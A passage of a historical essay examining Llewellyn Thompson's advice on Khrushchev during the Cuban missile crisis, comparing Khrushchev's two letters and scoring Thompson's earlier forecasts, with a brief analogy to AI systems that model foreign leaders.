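# Llewellyn Thompson and the Weight of Advisers Who Claim to Know an Adversary's Mind

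## The Cuban missile crisis, the two Soviet letters and Llewellyn Thompson

On Saturday 27 October 1962, President John F. Kennedy saw two ways to get Soviet nuclear missiles out of Cuba. The United States could bomb the missile sites and invade the island, at the risk of nuclear war with the Soviet Union, or it could accept the trade that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had proposed in a broadcast that morning, in which the Soviet missiles would leave Cuba if American missiles left Turkey. Llewellyn Thompson, a diplomat who had come home from Moscow three months earlier, thought Khrushchev might still settle for a promise not to invade Cuba, which he had seemed to ask for in a private letter the day before. Kennedy's reply that evening took up the proposal in the private letter, and on Sunday Khrushchev announced that the missiles would go. Because Kennedy secretly taped the discussion,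 the crisis is an unusually good case for studying how far such a decision should rely on one man's reading of another.

### The missiles and the blockade

An American U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, photographed the missile sites on 14 October. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, told Kennedy at 8:45 a.m. on the 16th, and by 11:45, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume XI*, the president was meeting with his principal advisers. *One Step from Nuclear War* (2012), by the historian Martin Sherwin, describes a Soviet plan for 24 medium-range missiles, with a range of 1,100 miles, and 16 intermediate-range missiles, with a range of 2,500. Together they could have reached almost all of the United States. Khrushchev's main purpose, in Sherwin's account, was to protect Fidel Castro's government. The United States had backed a landing by Cuban exiles at the Bay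 of Pigs in April 1961, and Khrushchev was sure that another attack would follow.

For six days the advisers argued in secret about bombing the sites, invading, approaching Khrushchev privately or blockading the island. Kennedy chose the blockade and announced it on television on 22 October. He called it a "quarantine", since a blockade is an act of war. Soviet ships began to turn back on the 24th. The blockade could stop new weapons from arriving, but it could not remove the missiles already in Cuba, and construction at the sites went on. According to the minutes in the State Department's *Cuban Missile Crisis and Aftermath*, by the morning of the 26th Kennedy was telling his advisers that the missiles would come out "only by invading Cuba or by trading", the same two options he faced on the 27th.

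In *National Security Action Memorandum 196* (1962) Kennedy made his advisers a formal body, the Executive Committee of the National Security Council, or ExComm, and told them to meet daily at ten. The members included the vice-president, the secretaries of state, defence and the treasury, the attorney general (the president's brother Robert), the head of the CIA, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the "Ambassador-at-Large", Thompson. The committee's role was to advise Kennedy, who made the decisions; Sherwin counts the belief that the committee dictated his policy among the lasting distortions of the story. Welch and Blight report in *The Eleventh Hour of the Cuban Missile Crisis* that no participant except the president and possibly his brother knew the meetings were being recorded. Historians can use the tapes to check what each adviser later remembered saying against what he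 said at the time, and the two often differ.

### The Jupiters and the plan of attack

The United States had placed 45 Jupiter nuclear missiles in Turkey and Italy under NATO arrangements. Turkey owned the missiles on its soil, while the United States controlled the warheads. American officials considered the Jupiters obsolete and easy to destroy, and Kennedy reminded the ExComm that he had wanted them out of Turkey for more than a year. Polaris missiles could do the same job from submarines, which an enemy would struggle to find.

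The Jupiter missiles' value was political. The National Security Archive (2023), a research group that publishes declassified documents, explains that the Turkish and Italian governments had accepted them as symbols of an American commitment to defend their countries. Giving them up would have little military effect, but every NATO ally might conclude that Washington would trade away allied security to solve an American problem. Kennedy also saw that if he refused the trade and attacked, he would be starting a war to keep missiles he did not want. The United States dismantled the Jupiters in April 1963, fulfilling a private assurance that Robert Kennedy had given the Soviet ambassador on the evening of 27 October. That secret promise makes it harder to claim that Khrushchev settled for the no-invasion pledge alone.

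The alternative to a bargain was an attack on Cuba, possibly within days. At the ExComm's four o'clock meeting on the 27th, General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, presented their recommendation for a major air strike on Monday the 29th, unless the Soviet side disarmed the missiles immediately, and an invasion seven days later. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence, spoke of 500 sorties on the first day. By the end of the meeting he thought invasion "almost inevitable", according to the JFK Library's *Summary Record of the Eighth Meeting of the Executive Committee* (1962). But a later account in *Time* gives a figure of 1,080 sorties for the first day, and describes 180,000 troops waiting in ports in the south-eastern United States.

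Kennedy had not ordered any of this, and his military advisers were less united on attacking quickly than their paper suggests. The State Department's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 27*, show McNamara asking that afternoon whether the chiefs agreed on an attack at first light. The commandant of the Marine Corps answered no, and McNamara said he would not have accepted a recommendation to attack "now". But preparations continued, and that evening Kennedy approved a call-up, required by the invasion plan, of 24 air reserve squadrons with about 14,000 people.

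The planners also underestimated what an invading force would meet. The CIA estimated that there were 10,000 to 12,000 Soviet troops in Cuba, when there were more than 40,000, and it did not know that they had short-range nuclear weapons to use against a landing. That same Saturday, a Soviet air-defence missile shot down a U-2 over the island and killed its pilot. Most officials in Washington assumed Moscow had ordered the attack, though according to Sherwin the local commander had acted without authority.

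### Two letters in two days

Khrushchev's two messages reached Kennedy in the middle of this. The table sets them side by side; Washington was seven hours behind Moscow.

| | First letter | Second letter |
|---|---|---|
| Delivered to the US embassy in Moscow | 26 October, 4:43 p.m. (9:43 a.m. in Washington) | 27 October, 5 p.m. (10 a.m. in Washington) |
| Arrival in Washington | In sections at the State Department, 6 to 9 p.m.; at the White House, 9:15 p.m. | In pieces, during the ExComm's 10 a.m. meeting |
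| Audience | Kennedy alone | The world, by Moscow radio, with a copy to the United Nations |
| What the Soviet Union would do | Declare that ships bound for Cuba carry no arms; its military specialists would then have no need to be in Cuba | Remove from Cuba the weapons that Washington regarded as offensive; pledge not to invade Turkey |
| What the United States would do | Pledge not to invade Cuba or support anyone who might; recall its fleet | Remove its missiles from Turkey; pledge not to invade Cuba |
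| Inspection | No mention | On the spot, by people whom the UN Security Council would appoint, if Cuba and Turkey agreed |
| Time limit | None | Two or three weeks, a month at most |

The timing made the change of terms look more abrupt in Washington than it was in Moscow. Khrushchev's government delivered the letters a full day apart, but the embassy's telegram with the first one took about eleven hours to arrive in full. The State Department passed it to the White House only at 9:15 p.m., according to a note on the copy in Khrushchev's *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962). Kennedy therefore had the private offer for less than thirteen hours, most of them at night, before the public one arrived.

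The first letter, which the embassy sent on as the *Department of State Telegram Transmitting Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy* (1962), is long and emotional. Khrushchev insists that the weapons in Cuba are defensive, and he compares the crisis to a knotted rope that the two leaders tighten by pulling on its ends. He is indirect on the main point and never writes that the missiles will leave. He writes instead that if Kennedy gave assurances against an invasion and recalled his fleet, "the question of armaments would disappear". His offer about shipping is also unclear, since one printed English text has him undertaking that the ships *will not carry* arms, and another that they *are not carrying* any.

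American officials also had a second, more definite hint. Over lunch on the 26th, Alexander Fomin, a Soviet intelligence official at the embassy in Washington, suggested a possible settlement to John Scali, a reporter for ABC. The Soviet side would dismantle the bases under UN supervision, Castro would promise never to accept offensive weapons again, and the United States would promise not to invade. Kennedy was wary. That evening he told the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, that such reports were too unofficial for him to know whether they had any substance.

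In the second letter, the *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy, October 27, 1962*, Khrushchev demanded more than he had in the first, but he also committed himself much further. He stated outright, as he had not before, that the Soviet Union was willing to remove the weapons, and he accepted inspection and proposed a deadline. CIA analysts who compared the two texts that day noted that the second still contained substantial Soviet concessions. Its tone was harder, which makes it easy to remember the pair as a soft letter and a hard one.

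Khrushchev made the second offer publicly, which mattered at least as much as its terms. If he had asked for the Jupiters' removal privately, Kennedy could have sounded out the Turkish government in private too. Kennedy complained to the ExComm that the Russians had made the proposal "in the most difficult possible way". Before the meeting was over, the Turkish government had told the press that the idea was not conceivable. Bundy warned that the United States must not appear to sell out an ally for its own benefit. Kennedy expected the offer to win wide support abroad because most people would see it as a fair swap, and he thought it would be hard to find support for an air strike once he had turned it down.

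Publicity also constrained Khrushchev, because he could not drop a demand he had made on the radio without everyone, including his allies, seeing him do it. The private letter left both men more room. Few people knew what was in it, so Kennedy could answer only the terms he liked. His reply, printed in the State Department volume, also listed among Khrushchev's proposals the removal of the weapons under United Nations supervision, which was a firmer undertaking than anything in the letter of the 26th.

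Such a reply would work only if Khrushchev was still willing to settle on something like his earlier terms, and Kennedy couldn't tell that from the two letters. Bundy suggested that hard-liners in Moscow had published their preferred demands to block a milder offer drafted by others, in which case Khrushchev might have lost control of the negotiation. The CIA's analysts thought it more likely that the Soviet leaders, with Khrushchev still in charge but frightened, had come to expect an American attack and rushed out a public proposal to head it off. Kennedy needed someone who knew Khrushchev to help him judge which explanation was right.

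### The adviser who knew Khrushchev

Thompson, a rancher's son from Colorado, joined the American diplomatic service in 1928. He first served in Moscow from 1941 to 1944, and stayed when most of the embassy staff left ahead of the German army. As ambassador to Austria in the 1950s, he helped complete the treaty under which Soviet troops left that country. He was ambassador in Moscow from July 1957 to July 1962, and talked with Khrushchev often and frankly. On 3 October 1962, eleven days before the U-2 flight, he became adviser on Soviet affairs. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, called him "our Russian in the Room". The phrase is reported by Thompson and Thompson (2018), his daughters and biographers, who are well informed about him but hardly neutral.

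An *adversary specialist* is an adviser whose standing comes from special knowledge of the opposing leader or government. Thompson's came almost entirely from such knowledge. He commanded no troops and ran no department, and the ExComm listened to him about Khrushchev because he had dealt with him for five years. Kennedy had met Khrushchev at only one summit, in Vienna in 1961.

Kennedy consulted Thompson because he knew Khrushchev better than the others did, but this also made his advice hard for them to check. When Taylor proposed an air strike, McNamara could ask about the number of sorties and the targets, and judge the answers himself. Thompson's views on what Khrushchev would accept drew on years of conversations that nobody else at the table had sat through. The others could ask for his reasons, but they needed some knowledge of Khrushchev to tell whether those reasons were good or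 just well expressed.

A second specialist does not always help. Charles Bohlen, Thompson's predecessor as ambassador in Moscow, also took part in the early meetings. According to the State Department summary, the two men disagreed on 17 October, when Bohlen argued strongly for diplomacy and Thompson supported a blockade together with a declaration of war. According to Sherwin, however, both argued for a military strike in those first days because they assumed Khrushchev meant to use the missiles to force the Western powers out of Berlin. So Kennedy either had no obvious way to choose between two experts with nearly the same background, or heard both of them recommend a step towards war.

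The same question arises for an AI adversary model, an AI system that officials ask to speak as a particular foreign leader or government, or to predict how that leader or government will behave. Officials would consult it for an assessment of the adversary that they could not make themselves, so they too would struggle to tell whether the assessment was right.

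## How Thompson knew Khrushchev and how his earlier forecasts turned out

Kennedy had no direct way to check Thompson's reading of Khrushchev, but he could have asked how Thompson's earlier readings turned out. The evidence on that is better today than in 1962. Thompson's cables from Moscow are in print, researchers have published the Soviet minutes of one of his last talks with Khrushchev, and Kennedy taped him twice in the ten weeks before the crisis.

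### From wartime Moscow to Khrushchev's table

In the autumn of 1944, Thompson first wrote down what he had learned in wartime Moscow, in a 44-page paper on the Soviet system and its foreign policy. According to *The Kremlinologist* (Thompson and Thompson, 2018), he wanted to help American officials work with the Soviet government after the war. He described a closed state, suspicious of foreigners, whose people had little contact with the outside world. In the text the National Security Archive published, he also observed that Soviet leaders paid lip service to some widely held principles because refusing would make trouble for them. He hoped the Soviet Union would cooperate with other countries "at least for a few years".

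Thompson gave the paper to George Kennan, a friend and fellow diplomat, to polish. Kennan returned it from Moscow in August 1945 with a letter, also at the National Security Archive, regretting that he had started on it the previous winter and never found time to finish. The paper did not reach the State Department. Six months later Kennan sent Washington his own "Long Telegram", which became a founding text of the American policy of containing Soviet power. Thompson had been more hopeful than Kennan, concluding that a government could still deal with the Soviet system if it understood it.

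As ambassador, Thompson came to know Khrushchev personally. He toured the United States with Khrushchev in 1959 and could talk to him in Russian, and their wives got on well. Naftali (2001), in *The Presidential Recordings: John F. Kennedy*, prints a conversation of 8 August 1962 in which Thompson told Kennedy about a farewell present for Khrushchev, a drinking cup with a false bottom. Khrushchev's wife, who tried to limit his drinking, had kissed Mrs Thompson for it. But early in 1961, according to Kempe, in *Berlin 1961*, Khrushchev kept Thompson waiting ten days to deliver a letter from Kennedy, and then received him only in Siberia, 1,800 miles from Moscow.

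Thompson was frank with Kennedy about the limits of his talks with Khrushchev. They "bob back and forth", he said, and in Russian they went so fast that he had little time to think. Khrushchev had told him that he "understood" the president's decision to call up troops in 1961, but Thompson did not know what he meant and had found no chance to ask. Naftali and Zelikow (2001), who edited the tapes from that autumn in *The Presidential Recordings: John F. Kennedy*, considered Bohlen, Thompson's predecessor in Moscow, the better linguist.

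Khrushchev raised Berlin more often than any other subject. West Berlin, with more than two million people, lay deep inside communist East Germany, and American, British and French troops were there under occupation rights from the Second World War. In November 1958 Khrushchev threatened to sign a separate peace treaty with East Germany, which in his view would end those rights and give the East Germans control of the routes into the city. The Western powers could not defend West Berlin with the troops they had there, so they relied on the threat that a war over it would become nuclear.

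### Supper at the ice show

On 23 May 1961, eleven days before his summit with Kennedy in Vienna, Khrushchev invited Thompson and his wife to his box at an American ice show in Moscow. At the interval they sat down to supper in the next room and never went back to the show. Khrushchev admitted that he had seen enough ice shows and wanted to talk about the summit. Thompson could not take notes, and he cautioned in his cable the next day (the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*) that he might have the order of the conversation wrong.

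Khrushchev said that without an agreement on Berlin he would sign the treaty in the autumn or winter, after the West German elections and probably after the Soviet Communist Party's congress. He expected great tension but no war, because only a madman would want one. Thompson replied that if anyone used force to cut American communications with Berlin, the United States would respond with force. He also pointed out that it was Khrushchev who would be changing the existing situation. Khrushchev answered that it was the Americans who would have to cross the frontier.

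Thompson then tried to find out what Khrushchev needed. He asked about the refugees leaving East Germany through Berlin, but Khrushchev dismissed the question. Thompson said that, in his personal opinion, a solution on Germany's eastern frontiers would not be too difficult. When he suggested leaving matters as they were, Khrushchev said "with some heat" that the Americans seemed to want to damage Soviet prestige. He added that he had originally meant to act within six months, and thirty months had passed.

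Khrushchev also suggested that both sides cut their troops in Germany by about a third. The State Department's printed text leaves out five and a half lines here, but Thompson and Thompson give the exchange from the complete cable. Thompson said he would rather deal with Russians than leave the peace of the area to Germans, and added, "I refuse to believe that your Germans are any better than ours." Khrushchev laughed, reached across the table and offered to shake on it. Afterwards he seemed embarrassed.

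In a second cable that day Thompson described Khrushchev as "deadly serious" about the treaty. He advised Kennedy to discuss Berlin with only interpreters in the room, since Khrushchev would find it hard to give ground in front of his aides. But in the first cable he had also written that Khrushchev seemed to be looking for a way out. Thompson did not choose between these two readings, which left open whether Khrushchev would sign the treaty or put it off again. He saw a proud man who had committed himself too far and wanted to back down without humiliation, and he gave the ExComm much the same picture on 27 October 1962.

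The supper also shows why Khrushchev's remarks to Thompson should be read with caution. Khrushchev knew that Thompson would report everything to Washington, and told him so. He also dismissed the refugees as unimportant, but they mattered so much that the East Germans built the Berlin Wall in August 1961 to stop them from leaving.

### The farewell of July 1962

Thompson last talked with Khrushchev as ambassador on 25 July 1962, for two hours in the morning and three more that afternoon at Khrushchev's dacha, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. The National Security Archive provides the Soviet minutes of the morning talk as *Minutes of the Conversation Between N. S. Khrushchev and U.S. Ambassador* (1962). By that day, the Soviet Union had begun secretly moving missiles and some 40,000 troops to Cuba.

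Khrushchev talked about Cuba several times that morning. He said he was thinking of sending five fishing vessels to explore Cuban waters and might base them there if the catch was good and Castro agreed. He complained that an American destroyer had ordered a Soviet ship near the island to stop, and he asked Thompson to find out from the president when American planes would stop "pirating" on the sea routes by diving at Soviet ships. He told Thompson, "You are not pleased with our good relations with Cuba ..."

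In July, these remarks sounded like things Khrushchev had been saying for years, though anyone who knows what happened in October can find hints in them. Soviet crews also had their own reasons to resent low-flying aircraft. When the subject came up again in September, Thompson attributed the Soviet complaint to prestige. By then, the ships' cargo also gave Khrushchev a practical reason to keep American planes away. About a week after Thompson's farewell, Kennedy told a Soviet intelligence officer, Georgi Bolshakov, that he would suspend air reconnaissance of ships bound for Cuba if Moscow set the Berlin issue aside for a while. Naftali writes that Thompson certainly did not know about that meeting.

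On Berlin, Khrushchev repeated at length that he would sign the treaty. He asked Thompson to find out from Kennedy in confidence whether it would be more convenient before or after the American elections in November. Thompson thought it would be more convenient after them. Khrushchev then said he could not promise to sign that year, though failing to do so would reflect badly on him.

Thompson split his report into several cables by subject. In the Berlin cable, a second State Department *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, he wrote that Khrushchev felt "he had to move ahead but deeply troubled". He thought Khrushchev was sincere in calling Berlin the one obstacle to good relations. In the cable on military matters, a third State Department *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, he reported that Khrushchev constantly referred to the U-2. Neither cable mentions Cuba.

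The farewell shows the limits of Thompson's knowledge of Khrushchev. After five years and five hours of conversation in one day, he could describe Khrushchev's mood and the commitment that troubled him, but he had no idea of the largest thing Khrushchev was doing. Khrushchev was good at keeping secrets while seeming to hold nothing back, and knowing him well gave little protection against that.

### A scorecard

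A forecast is easy to score if it names an event that might not happen and gives a deadline. Many of Thompson's statements do neither. Some describe what Khrushchev wanted, and others give advice that only implies a forecast. He also based some statements on what Khrushchev had just told him. The table includes all of these because Kennedy had to rely on them all. It draws on the cables and tapes that historians have discussed most, so it probably contains more disputed cases than a random sample of his reporting would.

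| Date | What Thompson expected | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 1944 | The Soviet Union might cooperate with other states for a few years | The wartime alliance collapsed within about three | Wrong, though he wrote it as a hope |
| May 1960 | Khrushchev would not sign the German treaty after walking out of the Paris summit | He did not sign | Right, by Thompson's own later account |
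| Early 1961 | A complete break between Moscow and communist China was possible | The two governments split openly within a few years | Right, but he only declined to rule it out |
| 24 May 1961 | Khrushchev was "deadly serious" about a separate treaty | He had still not signed by October 1962 | Wrong as a forecast of action; perhaps true of his mood |
| 27 May 1961 | Khrushchev would put off a crisis until after the party congress in October | The Wall went up in August | Wrong on the timing of the crisis, right that no treaty came first |
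| 27 May 1961 | Outright refusal to negotiate would make war or Western retreat "close to 50-50" | Kennedy did not refuse outright | No test |
| 27 May 1961 | At Vienna, Khrushchev might try to slide over Berlin | He threatened a crisis over it | Wrong, though hedged |
| July 1962 | Khrushchev would start a new Berlin campaign, probably at the United Nations, but would not go to war over it | The campaign came; then the missile crisis overtook it | Right on the campaign, which Khrushchev had announced to him |
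| 29 September 1962 | Khrushchev did not want a real risk of war | He was already placing missiles in Cuba | Wrong about the risks he would take |
| 29 September 1962 | If the United States attacked Cuba, a Soviet move on Iran was likelier than one on Berlin | The United States did not attack | No test |
| 18–20 October 1962 | A blockade with a demand for removal would work better than one with an offer of talks | Ships turned back; the missiles left after threats and a bargain | Partly right |
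| 16–24 October 1962 | The missiles were mainly meant for a showdown over Berlin | Khrushchev let the Berlin issue drop after the crisis | Disputed |

Thompson's clearest success came in May 1960. Khrushchev had broken up a summit in Paris over an American U-2 that his forces had shot down, and then travelled to East Berlin. Thompson told Kennedy two years later that "everybody" had expected Khrushchev to announce the treaty there. Thompson, who was in Moscow, had cabled the American delegation in Paris that Khrushchev would not. Khrushchev had already given de Gaulle a written demand for an American apology, and Thompson reasoned that it was so offensive that Khrushchev must have wanted the summit to fail. If he had wrecked the summit to avoid a confrontation over Berlin, he was unlikely to start one a few days later.

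Thompson's forecast went against the general expectation and could have failed within days. He based it on something Khrushchev had done. Kennedy would have had more reason to trust Thompson's October advice if there were a dozen cases like this one, but the documents contain only one, and the evidence for what others expected comes from Thompson himself.

In the same conversation, Thompson gave explanations that would be much harder to test. Kennedy asked whether Khrushchev's warmth after his 1959 talks with Eisenhower had been propaganda. Thompson thought much of it was real, but that the quarrel with China was a large part of the reason for it, because Khrushchev wanted to show that his policy of better relations with America was working. When Kennedy asked why Khrushchev had been so tough at Vienna, Thompson again pointed to China, saying that some of Khrushchev's colleagues wanted to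 repair relations with it. Both explanations may be correct, but if the same quarrel can produce either friendliness or threats, Kennedy could not have used it to predict which to expect at the next meeting.

### "Sweetness and light"

The best-known criticism of Thompson's record concerns a cable he sent on 27 May 1961, a week before Vienna (State Department, *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, 1961). He wrote that it was "quite possible" Khrushchev would try to "slide over Berlin problem in sweetness and light atmosphere". Some scholars later quoted the phrase as evidence that he had left Kennedy unprepared for a brutal meeting. Thompson and Thompson reply that these scholars omitted part of the sentence, and that their father was warning against a familiar tactic. The cable's next sentence supports them: "In this event believe President should force issue."

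Thompson also argued in the cable that Khrushchev had staked so much prestige on Berlin that a completely negative American position would probably lead to the "close to 50-50" danger in the table. He wrote that each side thought the other would not risk war, and that by the time Khrushchev realized he had misjudged the Americans, it would probably be too late to retreat. He therefore wanted Kennedy to convince Khrushchev that the United States would keep its promises to the Berliners, without trying "to saw off limb on which he has crawled". He suggested telling Khrushchev frankly that neither power could accept humiliation over Berlin, and looking for a face-saving way to put the problem off. The American ambassador in Bonn agreed that Kennedy should force the issue.

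Even when quoted correctly, the forecast was wrong. On 6 June Kennedy told congressional leaders that Laos had been the most important subject of the first day, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1961), but Khrushchev did not let Berlin slide because of this. Papers Past's *No Deadline On Berlin By Russia*, a newspaper report from the days after the summit, describes the two leaders warning each other that they would use force over the city if necessary. The report's source said Khrushchev had "put no time" on his treaty, while the editor of Kennedy's tapes describes a threat to force an immediate crisis that Khrushchev did not carry out. Either way, Kennedy came home struck by how tough Khrushchev had been, and a year later he was still asking Thompson why.

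So the scholars who quoted only half of Thompson's thought misrepresented his advice, but he had still raised the wrong possibility. He had said only that it was "quite possible", which covers almost any outcome, and his accompanying advice was useful whether Khrushchev was charming or not. The "50-50" is no easier to score, although it is the closest he came in these cables to giving a probability. It might mean that there was an even chance of disaster, in the form of either war or retreat, or that war and retreat were equally likely. A reader in Washington could have taken it either way, and the two readings imply very different levels of danger.

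### September 1962: the question about Cuba

The most serious forecasting error came on Saturday 29 September 1962, when Kennedy called Thompson and Bohlen in for an hour and a half to discuss a new letter from Khrushchev. The American government knew by then that Soviet arms were pouring into Cuba. Kennedy asked them why Moscow was going ahead "in this massive way", when there had been no sign of an American invasion in June.

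Thompson suspected that Castro was nervous, and thought that Khrushchev improved his standing in the communist bloc by helping a small country defend itself against American imperialism. Bohlen agreed. He said the Cubans had asked to join the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet military alliance. Moscow had refused because it did not want to be committed to a war over Cuba, he said, and had sent weapons instead.

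Kennedy was not satisfied and later asked again why Khrushchev, if he wanted a deal on Berlin, would do something in Cuba that made one harder for an American president to accept. Bohlen said that the Russians did not have "the foggiest comprehension" of American politics, and that Khrushchev probably had no idea of the effect on American opinion. Neither specialist suggested in answer to these questions that Khrushchev might be putting nuclear missiles on the island, which American intelligence analysts had judged unlikely.

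Towards the end of the discussion, Thompson said Khrushchev had felt, "at least up until recently", that things were going his way and that he needn't take risks. Thompson doubted that Khrushchev wanted "a real risk of war at this time", and so did Bohlen.

In Thompson's defence, he told Kennedy that he had not been near the State Department for two months and was uninformed, and his formal appointment as adviser was still four days away. His sentence about war may even have been right about what Khrushchev wanted, if Khrushchev believed he could install the missiles secretly and present Kennedy with a finished base. But Kennedy needed to know what Khrushchev was willing to do. Kennedy had noticed that the build-up did not fit Khrushchev's supposed aims, and both specialists explained the mismatch away.

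Bohlen did not provide an independent check on Thompson that morning. The two often finished each other's sentences. When they discussed Cuba, each built on the other's answer, and both overlooked the same possibility.

### The blockade and the demand

Seventeen days later Kennedy learned of the missiles. By 18–20 October Thompson had moved from his first, more warlike proposals to a blockade with an ultimatum, which Zelikow (2018), in *"Documentary Evidence" and Llewellyn Thompson's Berlin/Cuba Assessment of Soviet Motives*, distinguishes from a blockade followed by negotiation. Thompson wanted the United States to stop further shipments and threaten to attack if the Soviets did not remove the missiles already in Cuba. He opposed striking without warning. The New York Review of Books names him, Bohlen, McNamara, Rusk and Under Secretary of State George Ball as the advisers Kennedy followed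 in choosing the blockade.

This recommendation made sense only if two forecasts about Khrushchev were sound: that he would accept the blockade without fighting his way through it or seizing Berlin in return, and that he would then remove the missiles himself under threat. Thompson's daughters think persuading the others to take this approach was perhaps his greatest contribution during the crisis.

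The first of those forecasts proved accurate. Soviet ships began to turn back on 24 October, and Khrushchev left Berlin alone. The second is harder to judge. Khrushchev removed the missiles under threat, but he also received a pledge not to invade Cuba and the secret assurance about the Jupiter missiles, so nobody can tell what the demand would have achieved by itself. Kennedy also didn't fully adopt Thompson's version, since on 26 October he was still weighing an invasion against a trade.

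### Was Cuba about Berlin?

Throughout the summer, Thompson and Kennedy had puzzled over why Khrushchev was pressing so hard for a Berlin settlement after the November elections. When the U-2 found the missiles, Thompson thought the reason was that Khrushchev meant to finish the bases in secret, come to the United States in late November and force the issue from a stronger position. This was Thompson's most influential reading of Khrushchev in the first days of the crisis. Kennedy took it up and repeated it to the Joint Chiefs, the ExComm and congressional leaders. On 24 October Thompson drafted the State Department's guidance to European allies, which called the Soviet action "probably primarily geared to showdown on Berlin".

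The theory made delay more dangerous. If Khrushchev only wanted to protect Castro, Kennedy could consider living with the missiles or take his time bargaining over them. If Khrushchev wanted them for Berlin, delay would bring a second, worse crisis within weeks, in which Kennedy would have to threaten nuclear war first. Zelikow argues that this is why Kennedy felt he had to act in October.

No known Soviet document describes such a plan. Khrushchev proposed the deployment on 21 May 1962 to the Presidium, the Soviet Communist Party's top decision-making body. The notes of that meeting come under a heading about how to help Cuba "remain firm" and add only that "This will be an offensive policy." Don Munton and David Welch, in their history of the crisis, call the Berlin explanation "by far the least plausible" because no testimony or document supports it. The historian Barton Bernstein has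 repeatedly asked Zelikow for the documentary evidence.

Zelikow answers that the evidence is abundant and that the disagreement is about what to infer from it. Historians accept that between May and July 1962 the Soviet leadership planned the missile base and began shipping it, expecting to finish in November. They also accept that the leadership reopened its campaign over Berlin in July and later warned American and West German leaders that it would settle the matter in November. He argues that the two efforts were either connected or coincided by accident, and that calling them a coincidence is also an inference. In his view, they could be a coincidence only if Khrushchev and his colleagues did not understand what they were doing.

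Several details support his case. At a Presidium meeting on 1 July, the leaders reviewed the Cuban deployment, then discussed their new Berlin proposals, then returned to Cuba. On 6 September Khrushchev told Stewart Udall, a visiting member of Kennedy's cabinet, that the Americans could no longer spank the Soviet Union like a little boy, since "now we can swat your ass", and that he would do nothing about Berlin until November. The next day he added 12 short-range nuclear weapons to the Cuban shipment. Rusk wrote in his memoirs that a top-ranking Russian later told him Moscow had planned to use the missiles as leverage over Berlin after the elections. Khrushchev did not make the promised November move on Berlin after the missiles were removed.

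Rusk's story counts against Munton and Welch's claim that there is "no testimony", but it is weak testimony because it comes from an unnamed man through an interested party. The argument from timing is stronger, though Zelikow's two alternatives, a single scheme or a blind coincidence, omit other possibilities. Khrushchev had been threatening the Western position in Berlin, on and off, since 1958, so almost any large Soviet project of those years would have overlapped with a Berlin campaign. He could have sent the missiles to protect Cuba, or to make up for his shortage of long-range ones, while knowing they would also help him in Berlin. *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, a survey of recent scholarship, mentions work on pressures inside the Soviet Union as a further influence on his decision.

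Zelikow allows for part of this. He favours the view that Berlin was a prime motive from the start, but he describes another in which Khrushchev first saw the missiles as a solution to all his problems at once and gave Berlin the central place only later in the summer. He places the historians Timothy Naftali and Aleksandr Fursenko closer to the second view. The choice between the two depends largely on how seriously one takes the defence of Cuba as a motive. Sherwin puts it first, while Zelikow thinks it was always more of a cover story. Zelikow points out that Kennedy had firmly decided in March 1962 not to invade, and that a former Cuban intelligence official has said his service did not expect an invasion.

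The later-summer version fits the evidence best. By September Khrushchev was talking about Berlin as if he expected to be in a stronger position in November, and he knew what he was building in Cuba. But Thompson claimed that the action was *primarily* about Berlin, and no evidence from May, when Khrushchev made the decision, establishes that.

Thompson and Thompson find Llewellyn Thompson's theory of what the missiles were for unsurprising after Khrushchev's outburst at their farewell, when he promised again and again to sign his treaty. Khrushchev hid the missiles from Thompson in that talk, but what he said helped Thompson form the theory. Zelikow adds that Thompson had seen all the secret Soviet warnings about November, which most of the administration had not. His insight therefore came partly from access to the files. A careful reader of the same papers might have drawn the same conclusion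 without meeting Khrushchev, and the other members of the ExComm could have checked it if they had seen them.

### "Astonishingly good" or "erratic"?

Zelikow calls Thompson's judgements during the crisis "astonishingly good". He says Thompson was right about Khrushchev's motives, the blockade with an ultimatum and, on 27 October, refusing the trade over Turkey. By contrast, Stern titles his chapter on Thompson in *The Cuban Missile Crisis in American Memory* "The Erratic Expertise of Llewellyn Thompson". Stern argues more generally that historians cannot rely on the memoirs of Robert Kennedy and other ExComm members for what happened in the meetings.

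It is fair to call Thompson erratic in several of these episodes. He attributed the arms in Cuba to Castro's nerves in September and to Berlin in October. He moved from war measures to a blockade with an ultimatum within days. He called Khrushchev deadly serious about a treaty, and three days later thought Khrushchev might pass over the subject. Some of this was learning, since the missiles were new evidence and a good adviser should have changed his mind about Cuba when he saw them. But the changes were large, and a president who acted on Thompson's view of Soviet aims one month would have had to replace it the next.

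Zelikow's praise depends on judging Thompson only by the crisis itself, which leaves out the September meeting. He credits Thompson with being right about Khrushchev's motive because he agrees with him on a question that is still disputed. His approval of the blockade with an ultimatum is largely a judgement about policy. Everyone's advice also looked better because the crisis ended well. Thompson's daughters report that Washington gossip afterwards gave him much of the credit for the good outcome. Bernstein, in the Arms Control Association's *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later*, says that Kennedy's aides wrote uncritical memoirs presenting the crisis as a story of skill and wise leadership.

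On this record, Thompson understood Khrushchev's pride and his need for a dignified way out of commitments well, and he once used that understanding to make a bold forecast that came true. He was much less reliable in predicting when Khrushchev would act and how much he would risk. Kennedy had seen this for himself. He had asked Thompson what the Soviet Union was doing in Cuba exactly four weeks before Thompson told him, on 27 October, what Khrushchev would settle for.

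## What Thompson argued on 27 October 1962 and what it changed

Some of Kennedy's advisers already wanted to answer Khrushchev's first letter hours before Thompson argued for doing so. They learned of the second letter during the ten o'clock meeting on Saturday 27 October, when Kennedy read out a wire-service report that Khrushchev would remove his missiles from Cuba if the United States removed its own from Turkey. Nobody recognised the offer. Kennedy guessed that Khrushchev might be "putting out another letter", and Rusk asked someone to check whether the report was just about the letter from the night before.

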